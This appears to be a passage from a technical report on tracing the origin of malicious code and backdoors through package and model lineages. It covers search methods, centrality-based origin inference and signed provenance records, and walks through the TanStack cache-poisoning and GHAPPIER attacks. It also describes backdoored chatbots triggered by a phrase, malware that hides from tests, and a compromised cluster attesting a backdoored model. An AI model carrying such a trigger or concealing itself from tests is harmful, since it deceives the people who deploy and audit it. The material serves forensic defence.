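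Entropy measures how uncertain the investigator is. For candidates with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* bits. One yes-or-no test can supply at most one bit, so the average number of tests can't be lower than H. With 11,508 equally likely candidates, H is about 13.5. If the investigator has good reason to be 90% sure that the origin is one of 100 recently updated packages, H falls to about 7.8. Whether any strategy gets close to that figure depends on the shape of the graph. *Cost-Effective Algorithms for Average-Case Interactive Graph Search* (2022) covers the general problem of minimizing expected cost when the searcher knows the probabilities in advance.

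Ordinary bugs are much more likely to have entered in recent commits than in old ones. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,172 bug reports from the Linux kernel, the GCC compiler and the MariaDB database. Half of the bugs had entered in the most recent 0.69% of commits at the time they were reported. The paper's search tool counts how many commits back each candidate is from the bug report, and gives it a weight based on how many earlier bugs entered at that same distance from their own reports. It then tests the commit that comes closest to dividing the total weight in half. After four to seven tests, depending on the project, the weights become too sparse to be useful, so the tool goes back to dividing the number of remaining commits in half.

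In replays of past searches, BISCEPTER reduced the average number of tests from 17.12 to 12.73. For one GCC bug with 172,573 candidate commits, seven tests left 1,348 candidates with ordinary bisection and 15 with BISCEPTER. Ordinary bisection finished in 18 tests, and BISCEPTER finished in 10. But BISCEPTER was slower on another GCC bug, which was reported in 2020 but dated from 2013. It first tested six recent commits, which all had the bug, and needed 21 tests in total, compared with 17 for ordinary bisection.

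These odds may not apply to malicious code. People often discover bugs when they start using new code, whereas an attacker may design code to stay unnoticed for years. An attacker who knows that investigators start with recent commits can also plant the code early and wait. The GCC example suggests that a wrong guess about the odds need not add many tests if the search returns to the ordinary method after a few tries.

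The same research also depended on how Gao and colleagues turned branching histories into a single line. For GCC and Linux, they followed only the first parent of each merge, which keeps to the main line of development. Doing this for MariaDB would have hidden most of the relevant commits inside large merges and left only 113 of its 540 bugs with an identifiable origin. A search along the main line can show which merge brought in the malicious part, but the investigator then has to search the merged branch.

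In the Databricks figures, legitimate packages that attackers had compromised made up 7% of the malicious packages but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure. Attackers had created the other 93% themselves, so a compromised package had, on average, at least 1,300 times the exposure of an attacker-created one. A malicious package picked at random from the registry will probably be attacker-created, but someone who starts from an infected app, as the parcel company does, should look first at new releases of well-known packages.

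The 99% figure probably overstates the difference. EconoTimes reports that the download counts were monthly snapshots, taken when the researchers' scanner checked each package. They measure a package's popularity, not how many people received the malicious version, which might have been available for only a few hours. The figure also concerns how malware reaches users, and the malware may have originated elsewhere. Axios, for instance, was a compromised package, but the malicious script was in the attacker's own package, plain-crypto-js.

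Databricks found new or changed installation scripts in 78% of compromised versions and 4% of attacker-created packages. If a package is known to be malicious, such a change makes it much more likely that the package was compromised rather than created by an attacker. The figures don't include how often harmless updates change their scripts, so they can't show how much a change should raise suspicion of an untested package.

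### When tests give wrong answers

A single wrong test result can make the search miss the origin, because later tests cover only the candidates that remain after it. If each test is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a search that needs three tests gets them all right 73% of the time (0.9³), compared with 23% for a search that needs 14 (0.9¹⁴).

The simplest remedy is to run each test several times and take the majority result. With three independent runs, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, so all three steps of the short search succeed 92% of the time. This takes up to nine tests instead of three, though the investigator can skip the third run whenever the first two agree. For the 14-step search, three runs per step give a 67% chance of success. Five runs per step raise that to 89% but require up to 70 tests.

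Repeating tests can be very slow. *bayesian bisection* (2024), a programmer's account of tracking down an intermittent failure, estimates that ten steps would take about four days. Even then, a bad commit could have passed by chance. If the last commit marked good later turned out to be bad, all the others that had passed would be suspect again, and the search would have to restart with little gained from the earlier work.

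Bayesian inference can preserve that work because each result raises or lowers the candidates' probabilities instead of eliminating any of them. *Git Bayesect* (2026), which introduces a search tool of the same name, works through an example with four consecutive commits, each equally likely to have introduced the change. The test gives a positive result 80% of the time after the change and 20% of the time before it. A positive result on the second-oldest commit raises the probability of that commit and the oldest one from 25% to 40% each, and lowers the two newer ones to 10% each. Ordinary bisection would have discarded the newer two, but here a negative result on repeating the same test would return all four to 25%.

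The tool calculates the expected entropy after each possible test, then tests the commit that would leave the least. *Noisy Interactive Graph Search* (Linghu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule on graphs with branches and merges. In its experiments with people labelling objects, the rule improved accuracy by up to 52% and cut costs by up to a factor of eight compared with other methods. The paper also proves that the number of tests grows at most logarithmically with the number of candidates. For carrier-or-clean tests, the multiplier on that logarithm must depend on the shape of the graph, because a carrier with thousands of unrelated parents can need thousands of tests even if every answer is right.

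Google has tried Bayesian search on a large scale. The company doesn't run every test on every change to its code, so when a test fails, any of several changes might be responsible. Some tests also fail at random. Henderson and colleagues assume that a working version may fail a test but a broken one never passes. A pass therefore rules out that version and all earlier ones with certainty, while a failure only shifts the probabilities. Their method starts with higher odds for changes to files closely connected to the failing test, and it allows for the possibility that no change caused the failure.

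The team evaluated the method on 13,600 test failures, about 40% of which had no culprit. When there was a culprit, the method identified it about 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for plain bisection. It was better by a much larger margin at recognising failures with no culprit. Only bisection without repeats used fewer test runs overall. An investigator of malicious code could likewise include the possibility of a false original alarm among the candidates.

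Tests for malicious code often err in the opposite direction. If a package sends passwords to an unknown server during a test, the result is hard to dispute, but if nothing happens, the malware may not have run. Suppose a test detects 80% of infected versions and never gives a false alarm, and the investigator thinks the origin is equally likely to be among a version's ancestors (including the version itself) or elsewhere. One clean result for that version lowers the probability that the origin is among its ancestors from 50% to 17%, a second to 4% and a third to just under 1%. This calculation assumes that each repeat has an independent chance of detecting the malware, which is not true of a detector that always misses a particular backdoor.

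Mathematicians have studied searches with wrong answers for decades, often as guessing games in which the person answering may lie. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) notes that some strategies for searching a sorted list come very close to the theoretical minimum number of tests. If each answer is independently right with probability *p*, that minimum is about log₂(*n*)/(1 − H(*p*)), where *n* is the number of items and H(*p*) is the entropy of a single answer being right or wrong. For 11,508 versions in a line and 90% accuracy, the minimum is about 25 tests, plus a smaller number that depends on how confident the investigator wants to be. Majority voting with five repeats of each test could take 70 tests.

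*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal, 2015) extends this formula from lines to any connected graph, but its tests provide more information than a malware test does. If the tested point is not the target, the answer shows which direction the target is in. When the target is one of a hub's thousands of neighbours, one correct answer at the hub identifies it. A malware test on the hub shows only whether the hub is a carrier, so the investigator may still have to test all of its parents.

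An attacker may also influence which answers are wrong, for example by writing malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment. *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* (Dereniowski, Tiegel and colleagues, 2018) shows that a search with directional answers can still succeed when an adversary chooses the errors, as long as their share stays below a known limit of less than one half. But Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues cite a proof that no strategy can guarantee finding the target if the answers are yes-or-no and an adversary can falsify a third or more of them.

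## Inferring the origin from the shape of the spread

Every search so far depended on knowing which artefact came from which. Sometimes an investigator knows only that certain carriers are related, without dates or directions for the links between them. In the largest connected group on Hugging Face, that could leave about 247,000 candidates. The pattern of links can shorten the list, because the first members of a growing family tend to be near its middle and later ones at its edges.

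If a family has only two carriers, its shape doesn't show which came first, and further growth doesn't remove the problem. Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding the Root in Random Nearest Neighbor Trees* that the first two members of a randomly growing tree are interchangeable, so no method that makes a single guess can be right more than half of the time. Researchers therefore look for a *confidence set*, a list of carriers that contains the origin with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error they allow. A 95% list, for example, has ε = 0.05. A list of every carrier always meets this requirement, so the difficulty is finding a much shorter one.

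### Ranking the members of a small family

Suppose seven chatbots all approve refunds in response to the parcel company's phrase. The investigator knows which pairs are parent and child, but not which member of each pair is the parent. Model D is linked to A, E and F. A is also linked to B and C, and F is also linked to G. These six links form a tree, so exactly one route connects any two models.

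One way to find the middle of the tree is to remove each model in turn and count the models in the largest remaining branch. Removing D leaves three branches: A with B and C, F with G, and E alone, so the largest has three models. Removing G leaves one branch of six. *Jordan centrality* ranks the models by this count, smallest first.

| Model | Largest branch without it | Possible orders of spread | Probability of being the origin |
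|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 120 | 38% |
| A | 4 | 90 | 28% |
| F | 5 | 48 | 15% |
| E | 6 | 20 | 6% |
| B | 6 | 15 | 5% |
| C | 6 | 15 | 5% |
| G | 6 | 8 | 3% |

Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, introduced a finer measure called *rumour centrality*, which the third column shows. It counts the orders in which the spread could have reached every model from a given start, if each new carrier must have a link to an earlier one. From G, the second carrier has to be F and the third D, which leaves only eight orders for the rest. The formula for a starting model *v* is

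R(*v*) = N! / ∏ T(*u*)

where N is the number of models and T(*u*), for each model *u*, counts *u* and everything beyond it as seen from *v*. With D as the start, T is 7 for D itself, 3 for A, 2 for F and 1 for each of the others, so R(D) = 5,040 / 42 = 120.

If every existing carrier is equally likely to be the parent of the next one, all 316 orders in the table are equally likely, and a model's probability of being the origin is the fraction of orders that start with it. Crane and Xu (2020), in *Inference on the History of a Randomly Growing Tree*, prove that lists built from these probabilities contain the origin at least as often as stated, for trees of any size. They prove that the method also works when members with more children are more likely to gain new ones. Here an 80% list would consist of D, A and F, but a 95% list would need six of the seven models.

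### How often the best single guess is right

On a tree, the same point ranks first by Jordan centrality and rumour centrality, apart from ties. Each of its branches contains no more than half of the tree. Shah and Zaman asked how often this point is the true source of a rumour that spreads through an existing network with a random delay on each link.

How often the source can be identified depends on the network. On a line, the two ends of the rumour advance at random, so its midpoint drifts away from the source and the success rate falls towards zero. In a tree where every point has three neighbours, the rate settles at 25% as the rumour spreads. Shah and Zaman (2011) found in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* that with more neighbours the rate rises only to 1 − ln 2, or about 31%. It can approach 100% in trees that expand more slowly, provided the source has at least three branches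 and they grow at similar rates.

When the method picks the wrong point, it usually picks an early carrier. In trees where every point has the same number of neighbours (at least three), the chance that it picks the twentieth carrier is below 0.1%. A short list of central points is therefore much more reliable than a single guess.

### Why the list need not grow with the family

Bubeck, Devroye and Lugosi proved in *Finding Adam in random growing trees* (2014) that, for two standard kinds of random growth, how long the list of candidate origins must be depends on the allowed error and not on the size of the tree. The simpler kind is *uniform attachment*, in which each new point links to one existing point, chosen at random with equal probability.

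The list can stay short because early imbalances persist. Removing the link between the first two points would split the tree into two sides, and every later point belongs to one of them. Each new point joins a side with probability equal to that side's current share of the tree, so a side that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. This process is called a Pólya urn. In the long run, the share on the first point's side settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. There is therefore an 80% chance that both sides end up with more than 10% of the tree, in which case the first point's largest branch contains less than 90% of it.

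Cutting all the links among the first 100 points divides the tree into 100 pieces. Any later point lies in one of these pieces, and removing it from the original tree leaves the other 99 pieces connected in a single branch. That branch can contain less than 90% of the tree only if the point's own piece contains more than 10%. The chance that any given piece is that large is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.003%, so the chance that at least one of the 100 is that large is at most 0.3%. A list of the 100 most central points will therefore include the first point at least 79% of the time, whether the tree has a hundred thousand points or a hundred million.

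Greater confidence requires a longer list. The general formula gives a list of length 2.5 log(1/ε)/ε for an error of at most 4ε/(1 − ε), where log is the natural logarithm, so a list with 95% confidence has about 890 points. Crane and Xu found such theoretical lists too conservative for practical use. When the allowed error is very small, ranking by rumour centrality gives a shorter list, because its length grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε.

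The other kind of growth is *preferential attachment*, in which a newcomer is more likely to choose a point that already has many links, and this produces hubs. The list still has a fixed length, but that length must be at least proportional to 1/ε. The first point might attract only one child, which might become a hub. The first point would then hang from the hub beside many later points in identical positions, and no method that uses only the shape could tell them apart.

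The axios attack had this shape. In a drawing without arrows, axios would be at the centre, and plain-crypto-js, the obscure package that brought in the trojan, would look like any of the projects around it. Random growth only occasionally produces this arrangement, but it arises every time an attacker slips a small malicious dependency into a popular package.

### When some of the links are false

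A record of connections may also contain links that never existed. In *Finding Adam in noisy trees* (July 2026), Devroye, Lugosi and Maitra add false links between random pairs of points in a uniform attachment tree of *n* points. They prove that a list of fixed length, again of order log(1/ε)/ε, still works if the average number of false links per point grows more slowly than log *n*.

The method first discards points with few links. In a family of a million, the first point has about 14 children on average and the thousandth about 7, while three-quarters of all points have one or none. The method keeps only points whose number of links exceeds a set fraction of log *n*, and that fraction must be more than about 0.72. In a very large tree, so few points pass that a random false link is unlikely to join two of them, so the false links disappear along with the discarded points. The largest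 connected piece left is then almost certainly a genuine tree that contains the first point. Finally, the method ranks the points in that piece by Jordan centrality.

For the same amount of noise, Crane and Xu's *Root and community inference on the latent growth process of a network* (2023) had proved only that the list grows no faster than about *n*^0.8, which is about 63,000 for a million points. Their proof used only each point's number of links, which is a weak guide under uniform attachment because the best-connected points are often not the earliest. They suspected that the true length did not grow at all, and Devroye and colleagues have now proved it. In Crane and Xu's simulations, trees of 3,000 points had 2,999 real links and about 4,500 false ones, yet 95% lists averaged 42 points.

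The theorem describes what happens as *n* grows, so it doesn't give the number of false links that a family of a particular size can tolerate. No one knows exactly how much noise makes a fixed list impossible, either. Hubs make the list longer when the records are clean, but they help when there are false links. Crane and Xu showed that with preferential attachment, the average number of false links per point can grow almost as fast as the square root of *n*, because the early hubs still stand out.

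Devroye and colleagues extend their method to other kinds of noise, but they also require that no single point collect many false links. Logs from a long-running build server fail this condition because dependence explosion creates false hubs, which would pass the filter.

### What carries over to code and models

The results about list lengths are mathematical and hold for any tree that grows in the assumed way. Applying them to packages and models is an analogy. *Phase transition in the recoverability of network history* (2018) notes that using such methods on a real network amounts to assuming that the growth model probably produced that network.

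The largest model families on Hugging Face are poorly suited to this method because nearly all of their members came directly from the root. If Qwen1.5-0.5B had passed a backdoor to its direct derivatives, centrality would identify it as the origin, but that would already be obvious from a drawing of the graph. If its developer had deleted the model and all record of it, most of those derivatives would have no links to one another, so there would be no shape to analyse.

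Random gaps do much less damage. When Crane and Xu deleted 8% of the true links from simulated networks of 300 points, the average 95% list grew only from 14 points to 16. But registries remove artefacts because they know them to be malicious, as npm did with axios 1.14.1, and these may be the ones that connect the rest of the tree.

The tree must also contain only models that carry the backdoor. Centrality applied to a whole model family estimates the family's first model, which may be clean. If the backdoor entered at a later fine-tune, the relevant tree is that fine-tune and its descendants, and an investigator has to test the models to find out which belong. Under uniform attachment, this smaller tree grows by the same rule as the whole, so the theorem still applies. However, a test that misses some carriers could split the tree into pieces.

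Merges undermine the ranking because removing a point from a graph with many loops often leaves everything else connected. Briend, Calvillo and Lugosi (2022), in *Archaeology of random recursive dags and Cooper-Frieze random networks*, proved that a list of fixed length still exists when every newcomer has the same number of randomly chosen parents. Their method looks for points where two short loops meet, since the first point is almost always one of these and late points rarely are. The result has no practical value yet, because with two parents per newcomer, their proof's bound on the length of a 99% list has more than 280 digits. They suspect that merges make the first point easier to find, but they have not proved it.

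Two independent origins make the list longer. Crane and Xu simulated networks of 700 points that grew from two roots. A 95% list that had to include both roots averaged 12 points with preferential attachment and 155 with uniform attachment. When the method also had to estimate the number of roots, two was the most likely number, but with a lot of uncertainty.

Crane and Xu also tried their method on a real flu outbreak with a known source, among 32 students in a London classroom. The first student to fall ill ranked third, with a probability of 11%. The 80% list contained 10 students and the 95% list contained 19. These results fairly indicate how well shape alone can identify the origin in a small family, though nobody in the classroom was trying to mislead the investigators.

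An attacker can easily change the shape of the spread. In the seven-model example, G is the least likely origin, but it would become the most central model in the family if an attacker uploaded six copies of it, each with a declared link to G. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that new nodes attach to parents at random. Attackers already publish packages in bulk, so a large number of descendants is weak evidence that an artefact is old.

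A list of possible origins based on the shape of the spread is most useful for deciding where to look for better evidence. Upload dates or a comparison of the two models' weights might show the direction of a link. If D turned out to be A's parent, that would rule out A, B and C and raise D's probability of being the origin from 38% to 61%.

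## What declared and signed records establish

One trustworthy record of which artefact came from which can rule out more candidate origins than the shape of a whole family of related artefacts. Software projects produce several kinds of record between source code and installed program. Each kind supplies or confirms a different link in the derivation graph, and a link is only as reliable as whoever vouches for it.

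| Record | Link | Who vouches for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit history | One commit to the next | Whoever can change the repository | Authors choose their own names |
| in-toto or SLSA attestation | Source code to package | The service that built the package | The list of inputs may be incomplete |
| Sigstore log | Signature to a signer and a time | Sigstore, through a public log | No information about what the code does |
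| Reproducible build | Confirms source code to package | An independent builder | Many mismatches are innocent |
| Lock file | Package versions to app | The developer's installer | No information about what ran |
| Software bill of materials | Components to product | The product's maker | Components may be missing or misnamed |

### From source code to the installed app

The source code of the parcel company's networking library is in git, which identifies each commit by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the commit's contents and its parents' hashes. Altering an old commit would change the hash of every later one, so anyone with a copy would notice. But git doesn't check the author's name and stores whatever name the programmer's computer supplies. When attackers compromised the JavaScript project TanStack in May 2026, they used a commit under the name "claude" with an invented GitHub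 address, according to TanStack's *Postmortem*.

Suppose the maintainers release version 3.4 through a continuous integration (CI) service, which builds and tests code automatically by following a script called a workflow. The service can produce an attestation in the in-toto format. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, defines what the attestation should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists its contents as the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, and the hashes of the dependencies. The attestation also includes the hash of the finished package, which ties it to that exact file.

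Signing used to require a long-lived secret key that an attacker could steal. Sigstore, a free signing service, uses temporary keys instead. The CI service gives the running build a token identifying the project's repository, workflow and branch. Sigstore exchanges this token for a short-lived certificate with the same details. The build signs the attestation, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log called Rekor. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reports that npm adopted these attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024. It also notes that the attestations prove who built a package but not which registry distributed it.

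When the company's programmers install the library, the installer records the library's exact version and hash in a lock file. The company can then list the app's components in a software bill of materials (SBOM). In the conference slides *Securing the Software Supply Chain*, Enck warns that SBOMs vary with how people generate them, that tools use different names for the same package, and that links to source code are often missing.

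To trace the password routine, an investigator reads the records in reverse. The SBOM shows that the app contains the networking library, and the lock file shows that the installer chose version 3.4. The lock file's hash confirms that the copy being examined is the one the app received. The attestation for that hash identifies the build and source commit, and Sigstore's log gives the time of signing. The investigator can then search the earlier commits in git by bisection. If the source code in the commit used for the build is clean, the routine must have entered during the build or through something else the build used.

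### Checking a link by rebuilding

An independent builder can check the link between source code and package by repeating the build. A build is reproducible if the same source, environment and instructions always produce an identical file, so the builder needs to know all three. Linux distributions such as Debian build packages on their own machines and keep a record of all three. npm and PyPI accept finished packages from maintainers, who may have built them anywhere.

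Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, used only public information to study 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Crates.io (for Rust). Their biggest obstacle was finding the right commit. For packages without an attestation or an embedded commit number, their tool looked for a git tag matching the version. If there was none, it searched for the version number in commits made between seven days before the upload and two days after. If that also failed, it took the latest commit before the upload.

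Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds matched the published package, after allowing for harmless differences in timestamps or documentation. Most of the rest differed because of unrecorded tool versions, files generated by the CI service or changes to the source. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering until somebody examines what differs.

### The argument that signed provenance makes tracing scale

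Supporters of signed provenance hope that it will let investigators look up a history instead of reconstructing it. The argument needs four premises:

1. Nearly every artefact has a signed record of its inputs.
2. Nobody can obtain a valid record in a project's name without controlling its source code or its build.
3. The record lists every input through which malicious code could have entered.
4. The records and the inputs are still available after an attack.

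If all four hold, a script can start at any carrier and look up its parents, then their parents, until it has the full history. The number of lookups depends on how many ancestors the carrier has, not on the size of the registry. A computer could easily look up even the 11,508 packages beneath Cesarano and Monperrus's 48 AI projects. The investigator would still have to test the candidates, but would not have to guess what they were.

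Far fewer packages have attestations than the argument requires. Solarin and colleagues found attestations for the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, and between 14.7% and 42.4% had no valid link to a source repository. At a rate of 6.6%, about six of the 84 packages in Arafat's average JavaScript project would have an attestation. Attestations are much more common among actively maintained packages. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) sampled only npm packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years and found that 43% had an attestation on at least one release.

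A missing attestation can be a clue, since an attacker who uploads a package with stolen credentials bypasses the usual build. An optional setting in pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, blocks any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. When Santos-Grueiro tried it on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, it blocked 16, 14 of them because of a single security fix that maintainers had published by hand. It would also have missed most of the compromised packages in a census of npm malware, because only 17.5% of them had earlier evidence to compare against.

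### Mini Shai-Hulud

The attack on TanStack tested the other premises, because every malicious package had a valid attestation. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes. The malware stole credentials and used them to infect other packages the victims maintained. The wider outbreak, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, reached more than 170 packages, according to SLSA (2026).

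According to TanStack's postmortem, the attacker copied the project's repository, added a script of about 30,000 lines to the copy, and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into the original. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built the proposed code to measure its size. That workflow and the one that publishes releases shared a cache, a store of downloaded files that speeds up later builds. The attacker's script put altered files in the cache under the label that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes after GitHub saved the cache, the attacker removed all the changes from the pull request, then closed it.

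Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files, which read the project's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. A second merge a minute later started another run, which published the second malicious version of each package. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had made the tests fail.

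According to SLSA, npm's provenance meets its Build Level 2, although news reports described the TanStack attestations as meeting Level 3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, for example, attributed the Level 3 description to the security company StepSecurity. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent a build from tampering with another build's cache or accessing signing credentials. TanStack's builds had neither protection, and SLSA concludes that a Level 3 service would have blocked the cache poisoning.

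The attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. The second premise held, in a sense, because the attacker did control the build. The third failed because the attestations did not show the poisoned cache. SLSA's specification explains that provenance doesn't directly capture a build's communication with caches. An investigator who followed the listed source would have reached TanStack's main branch, but the attacker's pull request was never merged there. A higher SLSA level doesn't guarantee a complete list of build dependencies either. *package v1*, the documentation for a software version of the format, describes the list as "best effort" even at Level 3.

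The malicious packages also declared a dependency on a commit whose address began with the name of TanStack's repository, but the commit was in an outside copy, or fork. GitHub makes commits in forks reachable through the original repository's address, so the link appeared to lead to code that TanStack had accepted.

TanStack identified the route about two hours after the first malicious release. The publication times matched two runs of the release workflow, both runs had loaded the same cache entry, and the entry led back to the pull request and the attacker's commit. Most of this evidence came from GitHub's and npm's logs. These logs are much more detailed than an attestation, but projects don't usually sign them or keep them for outsiders.

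The trace still had gaps. TanStack needed to confirm from the logs that the size-measuring workflow had used the caching step. It didn't know what the pull request had originally contained, because the attacker had overwritten it several times. This is a problem for the fourth premise, since an attestation can survive after the material needed to explain it is gone.

The logs of affected companies can also provide evidence that TanStack's own records cannot. The attack hit Grafana Labs on the same day, and the company gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs, according to its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivered to users.

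### GHAPPIER

A smaller attack in September 2026, on the npm package dforge-mcp, produced an attestation that pointed directly to the malicious commit. The package runs a server through which AI models can use other software. Mascellino (2026) reports the findings of the security company CloudSEK in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. The maintainer had issued no advisory when CloudSEK published its report on 20 September, so there is no account from the project to compare it with.

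An attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September. The attacker could already change the main branch, and altered three lines so that any change to that branch would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without human involvement. The first malicious release, 0.2.20, didn't work. The next, 0.2.21, contained a loader called GHAPPIER, which fetched further malware, and was the latest version for almost 36 minutes.

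The CI service built the release in the normal way, so the release would have passed npm's signature check. The attestation is still in Sigstore's public log and includes the attacker's commit. An investigator with version 0.2.21 could find that commit with one lookup, then compare it with its parent to check whether the malicious line entered there.

A lock file that lists 0.2.21 is evidence that a project chose the malicious release, and CloudSEK recommends treating it as a warning sign in itself. But the loader ran only when someone started the server, so the lock file doesn't show whether the malware ran.

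CloudSEK couldn't establish how the attacker gained access to the account. Newer SLSA records might have provided more evidence about the commit, though not about the theft. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification includes a Source Track. Its second level covers a project's history and provenance, and its third covers continuous enforcement of the project's technical rules. Such records can show whether a commit went through the required review, which would help an investigator spot a change that an attacker pushed straight to the main branch.

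### What a valid attestation can rule out

Both attacks show that a valid signature doesn't make a package safe. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes another malicious npm release with valid provenance. A consumer who installs anything with a valid attestation would have installed all of these packages.

An investigator needs less from an attestation than a consumer does. Before reading one, the investigator has to consider that someone may have built the package on a private computer from unknown source code and uploaded it with a stolen password. A valid attestation makes that very unlikely, which leaves the named source, the build and the build's other inputs as the main places the malicious code could have come from. Enck therefore calls build provenance "extremely valuable for forensics".

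The next step is to determine whether the malware entered through the source or the build. In TanStack's case, a clean rebuild would have lacked the malware, including a 2.3-megabyte file far too large to dismiss as a timestamp difference, and this would have pointed to the build. In the GHAPPIER case, if the loader was already in the attacker's commit, as CloudSEK's description implies, a rebuild would have contained it too, and the match would have pointed to the source. A rebuild can therefore help locate the origin of an attack even when it can't detect the attack.

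Signed provenance makes some searches much shorter, but it doesn't establish the full history by itself. It would scale best if CI services also recorded the caches and other inputs each build used, and kept those records after an attack.

### Why a model's hash doesn't show how someone made it

The parcel company's second problem, the refund phrase, is harder to trace through signed records. A model file has a hash, as a package does, and changing a single weight would change the hash. The hash can confirm that two people have the same file, but confirming how somebody produced that file would mean repeating the training, which usually gives different weights.

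The cause is rounding. For example, a computer that rounds every result to a whole number might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, which rounds to 1, and the total is 101. Graphics processors keep many more digits but still round, and the order of their additions varies between runs. Software settings can force a fixed order, which sometimes makes a small run repeatable on identical equipment. But these settings slow training and don't help an outsider who lacks the original data or hardware.

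According to Cesarano and Monperrus, a training cluster that an attacker has taken over can still issue a valid attestation for a backdoored model, and repeating the training wouldn't expose the attack. The investigator therefore has to trust whoever signed the attestation. Researchers are developing hardware that can sign a record of what it ran, and statistical checks that compare a model with the range of results its training procedure should produce. Cesarano and Monperrus consider both promising but note that neither yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

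The same paper argues that in-toto and SLSA can't represent model histories because they allow only one parent. This seems too strong, since SLSA's format can list any number of build inputs, so it could include all 65 parents of the merged model BAHAMUTH. A greater difficulty is that companies often have commercial or legal reasons to keep their data and methods private. A developer's training logs may be the only record of how a model was made, and nobody can regenerate them if lost.

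In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models. It computes a hash for every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, optionally with Sigstore. A signature on the parcel company's downloaded model would confirm that the files were the ones the stranger had published, but not that the stranger had made them from Alder and Birch, or that either was clean.

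An AI bill of materials extends the SBOM to models, datasets and sometimes training settings. Cesarano and Monperrus object that these documents describe artefacts individually without connecting them into a history. CycloneDX has fields for a component's ancestors, so a producer could record the connections there. But only the producer would be vouching for them, and an investigator would need such a document for every earlier model too.

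### How complete model cards are

For most public models, the unsigned model card is the best available record of parentage. To measure the cards' accuracy, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 378 models from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models on Hugging Face. Two researchers compared the declared relations with developers' websites, code repositories and other documentation, and a third settled disagreements.

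Of the 177 models that declared a parent, 172 (97.2%) did so correctly. Some errors may matter little for tracing. One uploader, for instance, named the right parent but labelled the model a fine-tune, when it was the parent in a different file format. Hugging Face has no label for format conversion.

Missing declarations are a much bigger problem. The other 201 models declared no parent, but the researchers found that 79 of them (39%) had one. Only 172 of the 251 derived models (68.5%) therefore had a correct declaration. An investigator who treats a model with no declared parent as the start of a family will often stop tracing too early.

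The gaps compound over generations. If each link has a 68.5% chance of being on record, independently of the others, a three-link history has a 32% chance of being complete. The true figure could be higher if careful developers tend to build on one another's work. It could also be lower, because the sample covered popular models, which may be better documented than most. Even Google's gemma-2b-it, an instruction-following version of a well-known model, had no declared parent.

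Training data is even harder to trace. Of the 371 sampled models for which a dataset was relevant, 285 (76.8%) had no dataset listed. If the refund phrase came from poisoned training examples, the card would probably not identify the dataset that contained them.

A declared parent can also change after someone has used it. Over 17 weekly snapshots in 2025, Chen and colleagues found substantive updates to 13,666 parent models, more than a quarter of all parents. The count is approximate because their method relied partly on words such as "update" and "fix" in the titles of changes. A model card normally names the parent but not the exact revision, so an investigator has several versions to consider.

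Other parents are deleted. Users deleted an average of 6,190 models a week during the same period. Only 127 of them were parents, but their removal left 528 downstream models untraceable each week. If that rate held for a year and no model was counted twice, about 27,000 models would become untraceable, or 5% of the derived models in the study. A child's card may still list the deleted parent, but unless somebody kept a copy, the investigator can't test that parent or read its card to find the grandparents.

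### Legal duties to keep records

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will make some of these records compulsory for software and connected devices sold there. Under the Act's timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The duty to draw up an SBOM does not start until 11 December 2027.

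The SBOM must be machine-readable and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies. Manufacturers won't have to publish it, but they must give it to the authorities on request. They must also keep the product's technical documentation for at least ten years or for the support period, whichever is longer.

By Arafat's averages, the legal minimum of listing top-level dependencies would cover about 5 of the 80 packages in a Java project and 31 of the 84 in a JavaScript project. In the axios attack, an app that used axios directly could have met this minimum by listing axios but not plain-crypto-js, the dependency that contained the malicious script. The Act does not specifically require a record of which models a model was derived from.

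The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering model histories. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to document how they trained them and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from much of the documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

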